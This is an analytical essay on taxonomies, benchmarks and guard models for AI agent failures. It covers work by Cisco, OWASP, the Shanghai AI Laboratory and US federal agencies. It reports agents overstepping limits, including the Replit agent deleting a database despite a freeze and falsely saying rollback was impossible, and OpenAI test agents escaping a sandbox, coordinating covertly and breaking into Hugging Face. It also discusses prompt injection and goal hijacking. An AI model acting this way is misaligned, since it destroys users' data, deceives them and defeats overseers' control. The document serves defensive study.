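A failure is goal hijacking if the agent's new direction came from an identifiable external instruction, whether from a user, an attacker, a tool's response or a poisoned document. If nobody can identify such an instruction, it is an autonomy failure. Cisco separates the two because they need different controls. Filtering untrusted text can help against a malicious web page, but not against an agent that changes course unprompted.

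The word "identifiable" makes the label depend on the quality of the evidence. Suppose an agent reads 40 web pages and then starts moving files that it had no reason to touch. One page contained a hidden instruction, but the log kept only the page addresses, and the page's owner has since removed the instruction. An investigator would find no instruction and record goal drift, even though the agent was attacked. A "cause unknown" label would avoid this error. The Agent Incident Registry marks a fact as missing when its sources don't establish it, and a taxonomy's users could do the same.

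It is also unclear how the rule applies to messages between agents. Cisco classifies the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents coordinated through an unauthorized message board, as reward hacking combined with excessive agency. That is reasonable if the group counts as one system. But an agent that joined after reading another agent's plan received its direction from outside, so someone labeling only that agent's trajectory could call it goal hijacking. Cisco needs to specify whether the rule applies to each agent or to the group.

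The new category also fits awkwardly under the heading "objective". Chang and colleagues defined objectives as attackers' goals, and Cisco's *Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework* page described the taxonomy as organized by attacker objective, but an autonomy failure has no attacker. Cisco could rename the top level, but keeping "objective" does little harm as long as readers don't infer an attacker from it.

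### Constitutions

A short definition doesn't settle every real case, so Cisco writes a long specification for each category, which it calls a constitution. It borrowed the term from Anthropic, which uses written principles to train its models. According to Cisco, each constitution has more than 300 lines and contains the category's required elements, a decision flowchart, rulings on the boundaries with neighboring categories, worked examples, and decisions on earlier edge cases. A language model reads the whole document every time it labels a case.

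An expert decides what the category should mean, and AI drafts the text. Models from different companies then label the same conversations. When their labels differ, another automated step traces the difference to a passage in the constitution and proposes an edit, which the expert can accept, change or reject.

In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) tested the method on harassment, hate speech and nonviolent crime. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether the user intended harassment, they disagreed on 22.9 of every 1,000 ChatGPT conversations using a one-paragraph definition and 0.4 using the constitution. Cisco advertises this 57-fold reduction, which was the largest of many. The smallest was about 1.5-fold, from 2.5 to 1.7 per 1,000, when Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and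 Opus judged whether conversations contained hate speech.

Models also agreed with each other more often than people did. In a separate set of 392 test conversations, three people with the same constitution were not unanimous about criminal intent at a rate of 301 per 1,000, compared with 84 per 1,000 for three models. The people tended to choose one category for each conversation, although the instructions required them to judge every category separately.

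However, models can agree on a wrong reading of a rule. The three categories also concern the content of conversations, so the results may not apply to autonomy failures, which a model can identify only by following a long trajectory and knowing what the agent was allowed to do. Berlin and Swanda withheld the constitutions because they contain examples that people could misuse. That is a good reason to withhold a document about crime, but a weaker one for a document about goal drift, which outside researchers could help to improve.

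Cisco summarizes some of the rules for labeling autonomy failures. The labeler must consider the whole trajectory. A brief deviation that the agent corrects itself differs from one that continues or leads to harm, and a user's intervention doesn't count as self-correction. A rollback that fully restores the intended state may remove an outcome-based label, but the record of the authorization violation stays.

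### Applying the rules to a vending business

Wang and colleagues describe an agent that is hard to classify under these rules. Anthropic's Claude ran an office vending business for three weeks with the goal of making a profit. Customers kept persuading it to cut prices and give things away. It set prices to zero, approved unsuitable purchases, bought a live fish and eventually went broke. Wang and colleagues call this goal drift and file it under "accumulated behavioral drift".

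Under Cisco's rules, the labeler first looks at all three weeks, because any single discount could be good business. The labeler then looks for an outside instruction and easily finds the customers' requests. The customers are users, and they proposed the lower prices, so the case seems to be goal hijacking. The exception for self-correction doesn't apply, since the agent continued until the money ran out.

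But a customer who asks for a discount isn't necessarily telling the shop to stop making a profit, since haggling is a normal part of the job. If each customer asked for a little off and the agent gradually stopped considering its costs, the new direction came from the agent, and the case fits Cisco's description of an agent eroding its own constraints over a long session. Berlin and Swanda found a similar problem in their experiments. When models still disagreed about a case under a constitution, the answer often depended on how suspicious to be of the user.

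The constitution could settle this by making the label depend on what each request asked for. If a customer proposed free goods and the agent made everything free, the label would be goal hijacking. If customers asked only for small discounts and the agent went further unprompted, it would be goal drift. Under that rule, the vending business probably contains both, so the labeler would have to mark each step separately. A minimum price that the agent can't change would have helped in either case, so a developer could test that control before anyone settles the label.

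### One code for two categories

OB-002 meant jailbreak in version 1 and means agentic autonomy failures in version 2. The technique code AITech-2.1 also changed, from jailbreak to excessive agency.

The following figures are invented. Suppose a company detects the same number of failures of each kind in the quarters before and after it adopts version 2:

| Failure | Cases per quarter | Code in version 1 | Code in version 2 |
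|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 600 | OB-001 | OB-001 |
| Jailbreak | 400 | OB-002 | OB-001 |
| Autonomy failure | 50 | No dedicated code | OB-002 |

Although nothing changed, a chart of the codes would show OB-001 rising 67%, from 600 to 1,000, and OB-002 falling 87.5%, from 400 to 50. A manager might conclude that defenses against jailbreaks had greatly improved and move staff elsewhere.

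The errors can affect individual cases too. Cisco labels the Replit deletion AITech-2.1, and someone who looked up that code in version 1 would conclude that an attacker had jailbroken the agent, when no attacker was involved. A developer who combined old and new examples would train a detector to group jailbreaks with unprompted deletions. Cisco could make this kind of mistake itself, because it has evaluated its guardrail, which screens conversations for threats, on data labeled using its taxonomy.

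Cisco may have reused the number just to avoid a gap in the list. The numbering was already inconsistent in version 1. One passage in the main text of Chang and colleagues' report lists OB-002 as data theft and OB-005 as system manipulation, while the appendix lists them as jailbreak and persistence.

Other catalogues never reassign a number. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, gives each one a permanent identifier. For example, CVE-2026-25253 refers to a flaw in the agent framework OpenClaw that let attackers run code after one click. Microsoft cites this flaw among its reasons for revising its own taxonomy. A related list, Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), numbers the types of weakness.

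Kumar and colleagues make the same separation in the Agent Incident Registry. The Replit deletion is AIR-2025-0061, and it keeps that identifier even if the maintainers reclassify it. When they merge two records, the superseded identifier becomes an alias for the surviving one, and they never reassign it.

Cisco could have made OB-002 a permanent alias for OB-001 and called the new objective OB-020. The list would have looked slightly untidy, but old records would have kept their meaning.

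The definition behind a permanent code can still change. OB-001 kept its code and name but now includes jailbreaks. Each label therefore also needs a version. OWASP puts the year in its codes, and an older Cisco table cites "LLM05:2025" for improper output handling. That entry fell to tenth place in OWASP's 2026 list, so "LLM05" without the year would be ambiguous.

Maintainers should also publish a crosswalk between versions. Cisco's old labels are easy to convert to the new ones, because the old objectives for injection and jailbreak both become OB-001. Converting back is harder and requires the technique code, because OB-001 alone doesn't show which of the two a case was. This is a good reason to record the most specific label available.

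### Four ways to name a category

A category's name affects how people use it, because many of them will never read the definition. Maintainers generally name categories in one of four ways:

| Named after | Example | What the name implies about the cause | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Memory poisoning | An attacker corrupted what the agent stored | Well, while agents still have that kind of memory |
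| Technology | Microsoft's "MCP / plugin abuse" | The failure involved a particular protocol or add-on | Badly, if another technology replaces it |
| Outcome | Sensitive information disclosure | Nothing | Very well |
| Presumed disposition | OWASP's "rogue agents" | The agent turned against its instructions | Badly, if investigators find an ordinary fault |

Names based on mechanisms are usually best for a taxonomy used to generate tests, since they show which control to test. But investigators have to know the mechanism before they can apply the name, and press reports often leave it out.

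Categories named after a technology are easy to find. An engineer who has just installed an MCP server will look for "MCP" before "function compromise". In version 1, Cisco kept this advantage by listing 14 MCP threats separately and mapping each to codes in the main taxonomy. If people stop using MCP, Cisco can retire the separate list without changing the main one.

Outcomes stay recognizable when technology changes, and people can often identify them without a trace of the agent's actions. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, recently reorganized the objectives in its taxonomy around their impact on security. Its earlier list mixed outcomes, such as data leakage, with methods, such as jailbreaking. The disadvantage of naming categories after outcomes is that one name covers failures with very different causes, so it is little help in deciding what to test.

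OWASP's list for agents, published in December 2025, names its categories in several of these ways. The ten categories are agent goal hijack, tool misuse and exploitation, identity and privilege abuse, agentic supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure inter-agent communication, cascading failures, human-agent trust exploitation, and rogue agents. Because memory poisoning is a mechanism and cascading failures are an outcome, a single incident can easily involve both. Unsurprisingly, Kumar and colleagues gave more than one of the ten codes to 350 of the 451 records within the list's scope.

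"Rogue agents" is the most misleading of the ten names because it suggests that the agent has rebelled. Under Kumar and colleagues' rule for applying it, the category covers agents that behave harmfully or deceptively outside their intended function or authorized scope, including agents that an adversary operates. But an agent that steals passwords for a criminal is doing what its operator wants, and an agent that deletes files because it misread a folder name has exceeded its authority by mistake. A name such as "unauthorized agent behavior" would cover all these cases without implying a motive.

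Cisco's "reward hacking" has a milder version of this problem. The term comes from machine learning, where it describes a model that learns during training to raise its score without doing the intended task. Cisco applies it to agents in use that game a metric or a check. An observer usually can't tell whether training caused this behavior. The name is familiar, so keeping it may be sensible, but the definition should make clear that the label describes the agent's behavior and leaves its cause open.

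Wang and colleagues based their categories on observable evidence and avoided inferring intentions or mental states. By that standard, "behavioral drift" is a safer name than "goal drift" when investigators have only a news report. They can see that an agent's behavior changed, but they may not know whether its goal changed or it became worse at pursuing the same goal.

### "Goal hijacking" in three taxonomies

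Microsoft, Cisco and OWASP all have a category called goal hijacking or goal hijack, but they define it differently. Microsoft's category covers only adversarial instructions disguised as part of the agent's task. Cisco's covers any new direction from outside, along with jailbreaks. Kumar and colleagues apply OWASP's category only when an attacker's instructions or content redirect the agent's objective, decisions or actions.

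The table applies these definitions to two invented cases and one real one. In the real case, the user told the OpenAI model to post only to Slack, but the model published its work on GitHub because a contest's rules called for it.

| Case | Microsoft | Cisco, version 2 | OWASP, as Kumar and colleagues apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forged email tells an invoicing agent that it must "verify" a supplier by paying a new account | Yes | Yes | Yes |
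| A user gets a chatbot to write malware by presenting the request as a role-play | Probably not, since the request isn't disguised as part of an existing task | Yes, as a jailbreak | Only if the user counts as an attacker |
| A model follows a contest's published rules instead of its user's instruction | No, because the rules weren't adversarial | Apparently yes, because a document introduced the new direction | No, because there was no attacker |

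The definitions agree on the forged email, which is a typical attack, but differ on the other two cases. Counts of "goal hijacking" from the three taxonomies therefore shouldn't be added together, and a rise in one shouldn't be treated as confirmation of a rise in another. The contest case also suggests that Cisco should split its category by whether the outside instruction was malicious, because filtering out hostile text won't stop an agent from giving a harmless document priority over its user.

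The meaning of "excessive agency" varies even more. OWASP's list for LLM applications uses it for unneeded access or autonomy, which a reviewer can find before anything goes wrong. Cisco uses it for an agent that acts beyond its authority. An agent with far too many permissions that has never misused them therefore has excessive agency only in OWASP's sense. Cisco's sense can cover an agent that has only the permissions it needs, if it uses one after being told to stop.

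### Three labels for the Replit deletion

The Replit case shows how much the choice of label can affect the next test, even when people agree on the facts.

| Source | Label | What the label records |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco | Excessive agency | The agent exceeded its authority and ignored a stop condition, with no attacker |
| Wang and colleagues | Insufficient control | The user could not make the constraint hold |
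| Kumar and colleagues | Semi-autonomous action with realized harm | The agent ran consequential commands without approval for each one, and a real party lost data |

The labels are compatible. Cisco's describes the agent's behavior, Wang and colleagues' describes what the user could do about it, and Kumar and colleagues' separate fields record how independently the agent acted and what followed. Someone who had only Cisco's label might test whether the agent obeys a freeze and retrain it if it doesn't. If they had only Wang and colleagues' label, they would be more likely to test whether a freeze blocks the command even if the agent tries to run it. The second test matters more for a production database because an agent that has obeyed many freezes can still violate the next one. Cisco's advice includes tool permissions and stop conditions that can't be changed, but a developer would have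 to read past the label to find them.

Cisco treats ignoring the stop condition as excessive agency. That is the better label for the deletion itself, because nothing shows that the agent gradually abandoned the freeze. Goal drift, another of Cisco's three techniques, is also arguable, since it includes the erosion of stop conditions over a long session. Lemkin had used the agent for days, and it broke a second freeze soon after the first.

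OWASP's categories also leave unclear what counts as permission. Under Kumar and colleagues' rules, "tool misuse" applies when an agent uses a legitimate tool unsafely within its granted privileges, and "rogue agents" applies when it acts outside its authorized scope. Replit's agent had technical access to the database it deleted but had been told not to use it. The deletion is tool misuse if privileges mean technical access, and it also fits "rogue agents" if an instruction can withdraw authority. A codebook should say whether instructions limit an agent's authority, because many agents have access to things their users have told them to leave alone.

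The rollback could make the records differ further. Lemkin recovered his data, and under Cisco's rules a full restoration might remove a label based on the outcome. The unauthorized deletion would stay on record. Kumar and colleagues count the case as realized harm. Both approaches are defensible, but anyone comparing how often agents cause data loss would first have to decide whether recovered data counts.

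None of the three labels covers the agent's false statement that a rollback was impossible. Cisco mentions the statement in its account of the case but assigns only excessive agency. Version 1 already had a subtechnique for hallucinations and misinformation that would fit the false statement.

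## From a new category to agent trajectories: ATBench-Claw and ATBench-Codex

Cisco's revision changed how people and models label failures. At the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a revision also changes the data, because the lab's software generates trajectories from the taxonomy's categories. In April, Yang, Li and colleagues revised the taxonomy for the agent framework OpenClaw and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex (*Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex*, 2026). They left the generator unchanged and used the new categories to produce two sets of 500 trajectories, ATBench-Claw and ATBench-Codex.

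### Three questions about each failure

*AgentDoG* classifies risks separately by source, agent failure and resulting harm because earlier lists mixed the three. Those lists often put prompt injection next to unauthorized access, for example, although injection is a source of risk and unauthorized access is a possible result.

A risk can come from the user's input, from something the agent observes, from a tool or from the agent's own reasoning. The failure can be an action, such as skipping a required step, or text that is harmful in itself. The ten kinds of harm range from injury and financial loss to a task the agent did badly.

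Under the labeling rules in *ATBench* (Li, Luo et al., 2026), the source is the earliest factor that made the situation unsafe, the failure mode is the dominant unsafe behavior, and the harm is the main consequence. Annotators choose only one category for each. This keeps the statistics simple, but annotators would have to label the Replit deletion by its main failure and leave out the false statement about the rollback.

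Failure modes are the hardest to agree on. When three graduate students labeled 50 unsafe trajectories, their choices matched the benchmark's final labels 85% of the time for source and for harm, but only 67% for failure mode.

### From three categories to a trajectory

After drawing a category for each question, the software picks candidate tools. The pool for ATBench, the lab's original benchmark for guard models, has 2,084 tools. Some are real public interfaces, some come from earlier research collections, and the lab invented others to fill gaps. None of them runs, because a language model writes both the tool calls and the responses.

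The planning model can use one plan for both a safe and an unsafe version. Both versions then share a topic, so a guard usually has to look at what the agent did instead of spotting a suspicious topic. In some safe versions, however, the risk is absent.

Some trajectories have a delayed trigger. The agent first acquires something that looks harmless, such as a permission or a tool's output. The risk matters only several turns later, when the agent takes an action that depends on what it acquired.

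About 52% of AgentDoG's training data survived the automatic quality check. For ATBench, five reviewers also inspected all 1,000 remaining trajectories. They changed only 5 safe/unsafe verdicts but corrected at least one category in 129 of the 497 unsafe trajectories (26%). Sampling a category in advance therefore doesn't guarantee that the finished trajectory shows it. *StepGuard* (2026), a later paper on guard models, uses ATBench to test only the verdict, the more reliable part. Yang and colleagues describe no similar human review of the OpenClaw and Codex trajectories.

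### New leaves for OpenClaw, new readings for Codex

The original taxonomy had 32 leaves. The revision added 11 for OpenClaw and 4 for Codex:

| Question | New for OpenClaw | New for Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the risk come from? | Unclear identity of a sender or session; contaminated memory or session state; compromised skill or plugin; exploited flaw in a platform or tool; misunderstanding of which policy takes precedence | Instructions planted in a code repository; compromised software dependency or MCP server |
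| How did the agent fail? | Approval bypass; action beyond the intended scope; harmful chain of individually harmless tool calls; message sent to the wrong person or channel; unsafe unattended automation | Destructive workspace mutation; unsafe shell or script execution |
| What harm followed? | Compliance, legal and auditability harm | None |

OpenClaw agents keep information between sessions, install add-ons and send messages through several channels. The original taxonomy barely distinguished between these activities. Codex works on code, and Yang and colleagues fitted many of its failures into existing leaves by explaining what those leaves mean for a programmer. This changed the scenarios without adding leaves. "Corrupted tool feedback" now explicitly covers misleading test results, and "inaccurate, misleading, or unverified information" covers an agent that claims to have verified a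 fix without enough evidence.

Under the rule in the lab's later paper, *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), maintainers add a leaf when the existing ones can't describe a risk precisely, and sharpen an old leaf when its concept still holds. "Precisely" leaves a lot of room for judgment. For example, an agent that deletes important folders after a vague request to clean up temporary files falls under "action scope overreach", but in Codex the same mistake could count as "destructive workspace mutation". Restricting the agent to named folders would help prevent both, so one leaf with two sets of scenarios would probably have been enough. The leaves for compromised plugins and compromised dependencies overlap in much the same way.

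Sharing a leaf would also make the two benchmarks easier to compare. Since annotators already struggled to distinguish 14 failure modes, adding closely related leaves could make the labels less consistent. Yang and colleagues report no agreement figures for the new leaves.

Yang and colleagues were stricter about conditions that exist before anything goes wrong, such as excessive permissions, disabled guardrails and missing rollback points. They don't give these conditions their own leaves in the taxonomy, and recommend recording them in separate fields, along with whether an action needed approval and whether anyone could reverse it. A software flaw counts as a risk source only if something exploits it during the trajectory. This avoids labeling every poorly configured agent as a failure. But backups and permissions often determine how much damage a mistake does, so the generator should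 deliberately vary these fields too.

### Following one leaf into the data

In this invented example, the software draws the categories "session-state contamination", "approval bypass" and "compliance, legal and auditability harm". It also picks a contact list, a chat program and an approval form as tools. The planner sets the scenario in a charity where a data officer must approve any deletion of volunteers' records.

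| Step | Unsafe version | Safe version |
|---|---|---|
| The office manager asks the agent to remove duplicate contacts | The agent requests approval, and the data officer lets it delete three records | The same |
| A week later, the manager asks it to remove volunteers who have left | The agent finds 140 records and the old approval | The same |
| The agent has to decide whether to delete them | It treats the old approval as current and deletes all 140 | It sees that the approval covered only three records and asks again |
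| The agent reports back | It says that it has finished an approved cleanup | It says that it is waiting for the data officer |

The risk comes from the stale approval and involves no attacker. It falls under the session-state leaf, which covers outdated information as well as deliberate contamination. The final message in the unsafe version looks routine, so a guard has to compare the deletion with what the officer approved.

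Annotators could have labeled this trajectory with the old list, probably as an "unconfirmed or over-privileged action". The new leaf matters because it makes the planner include an approval process. Suppose the software draws failure modes equally often for the 296 unsafe trajectories in ATBench-Claw. With the original 14 modes, each gets about 21 trajectories. If a tenth of the over-privileged actions involved a formal approval, the benchmark would have about two such cases. With 19 modes, approval bypass gets about 16 trajectories, but each old mode drops from 21 to 16. Developers who add leaves therefore need to generate more data to keep the same coverage of the old ones.

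### Where the categories came from

Li and colleagues say they built the original taxonomy top-down, by dividing the causes and consequences of agent failures into parts. Yang and colleagues then analyzed the two new settings, citing OpenClaw's documentation on sessions, skills and sandboxing, and OpenAI's on approvals, internet access and shell commands. They say the OpenClaw leaves cover "common" risk scenarios, but they present no sample of incidents that would show how common those scenarios are.

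Documentation is a sensible place to start because it shows what an agent can reach and which controls are supposed to stop it. But it describes the product as its developers expect people to use it.

Evidence from elsewhere supports several of the new leaves. Microsoft's June account of malicious OpenClaw plugins fits the leaf for compromised plugins, and the OpenClaw flaw that let attackers run code after one click fits the leaf for exploited flaws if anyone used it. Microsoft's red team also found approval bypass and contaminated sessions in the agents it tested. These matches show that the leaves are realistic, but not that Yang and colleagues predicted the problems, because the agents Microsoft tested weren't necessarily built on OpenClaw and some of the evidence may predate April.

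The case of the emptied Gmail inbox fits less well. "Action scope overreach" covers the OpenClaw agent's deletions, but none of the 11 new leaves is specifically about ignoring a user who says stop. An old leaf for departing from a set procedure could include this, but a planner that draws that leaf will more often write about a skipped step, so the benchmark may contain few cases of a user trying to interrupt an agent.

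For coding agents, the closest comparison is the internal OpenAI model that broke out of its sandbox to publish a contest entry. The Codex revision has no leaf of its own for this, but it lists crossing a sandbox boundary among the sensitive actions the generator should cover. Alexey Grigorev's loss of 2.5 years of data involved a different product, Claude Code. It fits "unsafe shell or script execution" better than "destructive workspace mutation" because the data was on live servers, not in a coding workspace.

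Handpicked cases like these can't show how complete the taxonomy is. A fairer test would be to have people who had not worked on the taxonomy classify every failure reported in OpenClaw and Codex after April 2026, with "none of these" as an option.

### How guard models did on the new benchmarks

ATBench-Claw has 204 safe and 296 unsafe trajectories, and ATBench-Codex has 250 of each. Yang and colleagues had guard models and general-purpose models classify each trajectory as safe or unsafe. The false-alarm figures below are calculated from the published accuracy, recall and dataset sizes.

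| Model | OpenClaw: unsafe caught | OpenClaw: false alarms | Codex: unsafe caught | Codex: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG, 4 billion parameters | 93% | 21% | 92% | 28% |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 88% | 22% | 79% | 26% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 60% | 5% | 34% | 5% |
| Qwen3Guard, 4 billion parameters | 18% | 1% | 2% | 0% |

AgentDoG had the highest overall accuracy, at 87% for OpenClaw and 82% for Codex, and compared well with a general model about a hundred times its size. But its false alarms would be a serious problem in use. If 10 of 10,000 trajectories were unsafe and the OpenClaw rates held, AgentDoG would catch about 9 and wrongly flag about 2,100 safe ones.

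Yang and colleagues cite the January paper for this model and mention no retraining, so the model was probably never trained on the new leaves. A guard can apparently recognize many unsafe actions without being trained on the category that describes them. The comparison doesn't include the model from which the lab trained AgentDoG, so it doesn't show how much of the success came from that training.

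For Codex, the general models from the Qwen and Llama families had particular trouble with all four new leaves, along with older ones such as unreliable information. This is the best evidence that the new leaves point to real weaknesses in guards. But if the failures are spread evenly, each failure mode has only about 16 trajectories. A guard that catches 14 of 16 has a measured rate of 88%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 98%.

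The way the software writes a trajectory can affect scores more than the trajectory's category does. AgentDoG scored 93% on the first, 500-case version of ATBench and 64% on the 1,000-case version. Both versions used the same 32 leaves, but the later one had longer trajectories and a wider range of tools. The 87% on ATBench-Claw therefore doesn't show that its new kinds of failure are easier to recognize than the old ones.

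### Training a guard on the new leaves

Li and colleagues tested whether generated trajectories are useful for training. They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 2,000 of them, using the original taxonomy. Its accuracy on R-Judge, a separate benchmark of real agent records, rose from 81.0% to 87.6%, so some of what it learned carried over to real records. On ATBench, the share of unsafe trajectories for which it named the right failure mode rose from 3.0% to 12.3%, which is still low.

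The next version of AgentDoG drew on a pool of examples covering all 15 new leaves. The lab estimated how much each example would improve the guard's recognition of risks and selected about 1,000 on that basis. It trained one 4-billion-parameter model to give verdicts, another to name categories, and a "unified" model to do both.

| Accuracy | AgentDoG 1.0 | AgentDoG 1.5 | AgentDoG 1.5, unified |
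|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict on ATBench | 64.0% | 72.4% | 78.4% |
| Verdict on ATBench-Claw | 87.2% | 84.0% | 87.6% |
| Verdict on ATBench-Codex | 82.2% | 80.0% | 84.4% |
| Naming the failure mode on ATBench | 16.5% | 27.5% | 9.5% |

Version 1.5 did better on the original benchmark but slightly worse on the two that contain the new leaves. The drops were 16 and 11 trajectories out of 500, so they could be due to chance. The lab also changed the underlying model, the selection of examples and the training method, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the new leaves.

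The unified model's results suggest that learning to name categories helps a guard reach the right verdict, even though this model named them badly. *AgentDoG 1.5* explains that the lab had not carefully tuned it for naming. If the effect holds up, a good taxonomy could be useful in training even when nobody reads the labels. The effect would still support only the taxonomy as a whole, not any particular addition to it.

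The lab also tried its guard on a working OpenClaw agent, checking the whole trajectory just before the agent's final reply. In one set of tests, unsafe replies fell from 109 of 260 to 70. In another, they fell from 33 of 35 to 15, compared with 14 for the older Llama Guard 3. The lab included only cases in which blocking the reply could still prevent harm. In the charity example, the agent would already have deleted the volunteers' records before its final reply. Several of the new leaves describe actions like this, so a guard trained on them also needs to check the agent before it acts, as the paper acknowledges.

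### Training the agent itself

A guard only evaluates another model's actions. To make an agent itself safer, the lab trained Qwen3.5-4B on 50,000 ordinary examples of tool use and 28,705 generated trajectories in which the agent handled a risk correctly. It had used AgentDoG to filter out bad trajectories. It also trained another copy on the ordinary examples alone for comparison. It then trained the safety-trained agent further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for completing simulated tasks and for acting safely.

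| Measure | Original model | Ordinary examples only | Ordinary and safety examples | The same, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm score on AgentHarm (lower is better) | 57.5% | 45.6% | 20.3% | 18.0% |
| Successful attacks on AgentSecurityBench (lower is better) | 90.4% | 85.2% | 23.8% | 46.8% |
| Success on AgentDojo's tasks without an attack | 77.2% | 36.1% | 42.5% | 53.0% |
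| Success on AgentDyn's tasks without an attack | 49.4% | 25.0% | 6.1% | 22.8% |

The safety examples made the agent much less likely to carry out harmful requests or fall for attacks. They also seem to have reduced how many tasks it completed, but the comparison copy shows that they didn't cause the whole drop. On AgentDojo, the ordinary examples caused the drop, and the agent did slightly better once the safety examples were included. On AgentDyn, task completion fell further, from 25% to 6%, when the safety examples were included. An agent that completes so few tasks may resist some attacks simply because it can do very little.

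Reinforcement learning restored part of the lost ability but nearly doubled the success rate of attacks on AgentSecurityBench. Combining the two kinds of training raised accuracy on a function-calling test from 76% to 81%, but the agent still completed far fewer tasks than the original model on both AgentDojo and AgentDyn. The paper's conclusion that the combination guarantees general performance is therefore too strong.

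The two safety measures in the table involve malicious requests or attackers, so they are weak evidence about whether an agent will reuse an old approval by mistake. The main experiments also don't compare training with and without a new leaf. To test whether the "approval bypass" leaf is useful, the lab could train two agents from the same model on equally large datasets. One dataset would include trajectories from the new leaf, and the other would have more examples from the old leaves instead. The lab would then test both agents on approval failures reconstructed from real incidents, on other kinds of failure, and on harmless tasks where asking for approval again would only waste the user's time.

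## How long it takes for a failure to become a category

Cisco's taxonomy had no dedicated category for the Replit deletion until more than a year after it happened. The revision lag is the time between a failure and the publication of a category that covers it. During that time, developers who base their tests on the taxonomy may release new agents without testing for the failure. Publishing quickly also has risks, because early accounts of a failure are often incomplete or wrong.

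### Which stages have public dates

A failure can pass through seven stages before it changes how an agent behaves:

| Stage | Is the date public? |
|---|---|
| The failure occurs | Often, though investigators may establish it months later |
| Someone detects it | Seldom, because this usually happens inside a company |
| Someone discloses it | Yes |
| A database records it | Sometimes |
| Maintainers publish a category | Yes, though sometimes only to the month |
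| Developers write new scenarios | Only if they publish them, as with ATBench-Claw |
| Developers retrain a model | Seldom, since a release date doesn't show which failures the training covered |

The stages don't always come in this order. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face included plans to change how the company trains and tests its models before Cisco added its new category. A company with its own traces can respond before anyone publishes a category, but developers elsewhere have less information to work from.

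### The Hugging Face intrusion

From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped an isolated environment and broke into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had disabled certain safeguards to measure what the models could do. It says the attack was an unintended result of the agents' attempts to solve the test.

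Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published their investigations on 26 August.

The delay could also be measured from an earlier date. *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* (Shivam) reports that agents were leaving notes for one another on an internal OpenAI service in May and had found a way to reach the internet by late May. *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* (Washenko, 2026) reports that staff noticed the first signs in May but missed their significance in early July. The public explanation came about three months after the end of May, compared with 46 days after the attack.

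Cisco published version 2 of its taxonomy in September and cited the intrusion as an example. Its account of the intrusion mentions independent reviewers' finding that many agents recognized the activity as out of scope and continued anyway, so Cisco probably wrote that part after the August reports.

### The "control incident" category

On 16 October, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) created a category for failures of this kind, called an "SI control incident". SI stands for "super intelligence", the term federal agencies must now use instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). The agencies' *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices,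 mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision.

An event belongs in the category if it meets three conditions:

- One or more agents take significant actions that neither the operator nor an adversary directed them to take.
- Those actions compromise a policy, control or security measure, whether explicit or implicit.
- The operator had imposed it to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight.

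The event can happen during development, evaluation or use, and it doesn't have to affect an outsider. The agencies treat actions caused by a malicious prompt injection as instructed, so they don't count those actions as the primary cause of a control incident. They also exclude actions caused by a deliberate backdoor, which is hidden behavior that someone has built into the model. A "near-miss" is an event that stopped short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

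The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which an AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. One can cause the other, as at Hugging Face, but it is also a control incident when an agent makes an unauthorized payment or moves machinery without permission. By this definition, the agents' access to the internet in May was probably already a control incident, and their notes to one another were arguably a near-miss.

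The agencies draw the boundary slightly differently from Cisco. Cisco asks whether there is an identifiable outside instruction, while the agencies ask whether an operator or an adversary gave it. When an OpenAI model broke out of its sandbox to follow a contest's rules, that was apparently goal hijacking by Cisco's rule. By the agencies' definition it was a control incident, because the contest's organizers were neither operators nor adversaries. The agencies also refer to "one or more" agents, so they can treat a group as a single source, while Cisco's announcement leaves this open.

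The category is still too broad to be the lowest level of a taxonomy. It covers both unauthorized payments and escapes from test environments, which need different controls, so a developer would have to add subcategories before writing scenarios. It is better suited to deciding which events to report.

### Did the intrusion lead to the category?

*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes the guidance as following a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others reported that their models had escaped from test environments. It then quotes the agencies' remark that "these incidents" highlight the importance of traditional cybersecurity. In the guidance, the phrase refers to incidents that might occur during training and evaluation, and neither the introduction nor the definitions name a real event. Readers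 of the article will probably take "these incidents" to mean the summer's escapes.

The agencies had started work on AI incidents before July. ExecutiveGov traces the document to a recommendation in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and to a workshop that NIST held in May 2026. Raunak and Cihon (2026) presented the problem in *AI Incident Management* on 14 May, 58 days before the attack began. CISA (2026) published guidance on adopting AI agents on 1 May, jointly with the NSA and agencies from four other countries.

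This shows that the project predates the intrusion, but the category may not. After the workshop, NIST planned a separate document on agents that act outside their intended task during training and evaluation, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The summer's events could have prompted that plan or made it more urgent. Some of the advice, such as limiting communication between agents to intended channels, also closely fits the Hugging Face case. The agencies would probably have published guidance on AI incidents anyway, and a draft from before July would show how much the intrusion changed it.

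Cisco's announcement cites both the Replit deletion and the intrusion to justify the new objective, but this does not show that either case caused Cisco to add it. Cisco gives no real case for goal drift, one of the objective's three techniques. It had also probably begun such a detailed revision before the August reports, since it published within about five weeks of them.

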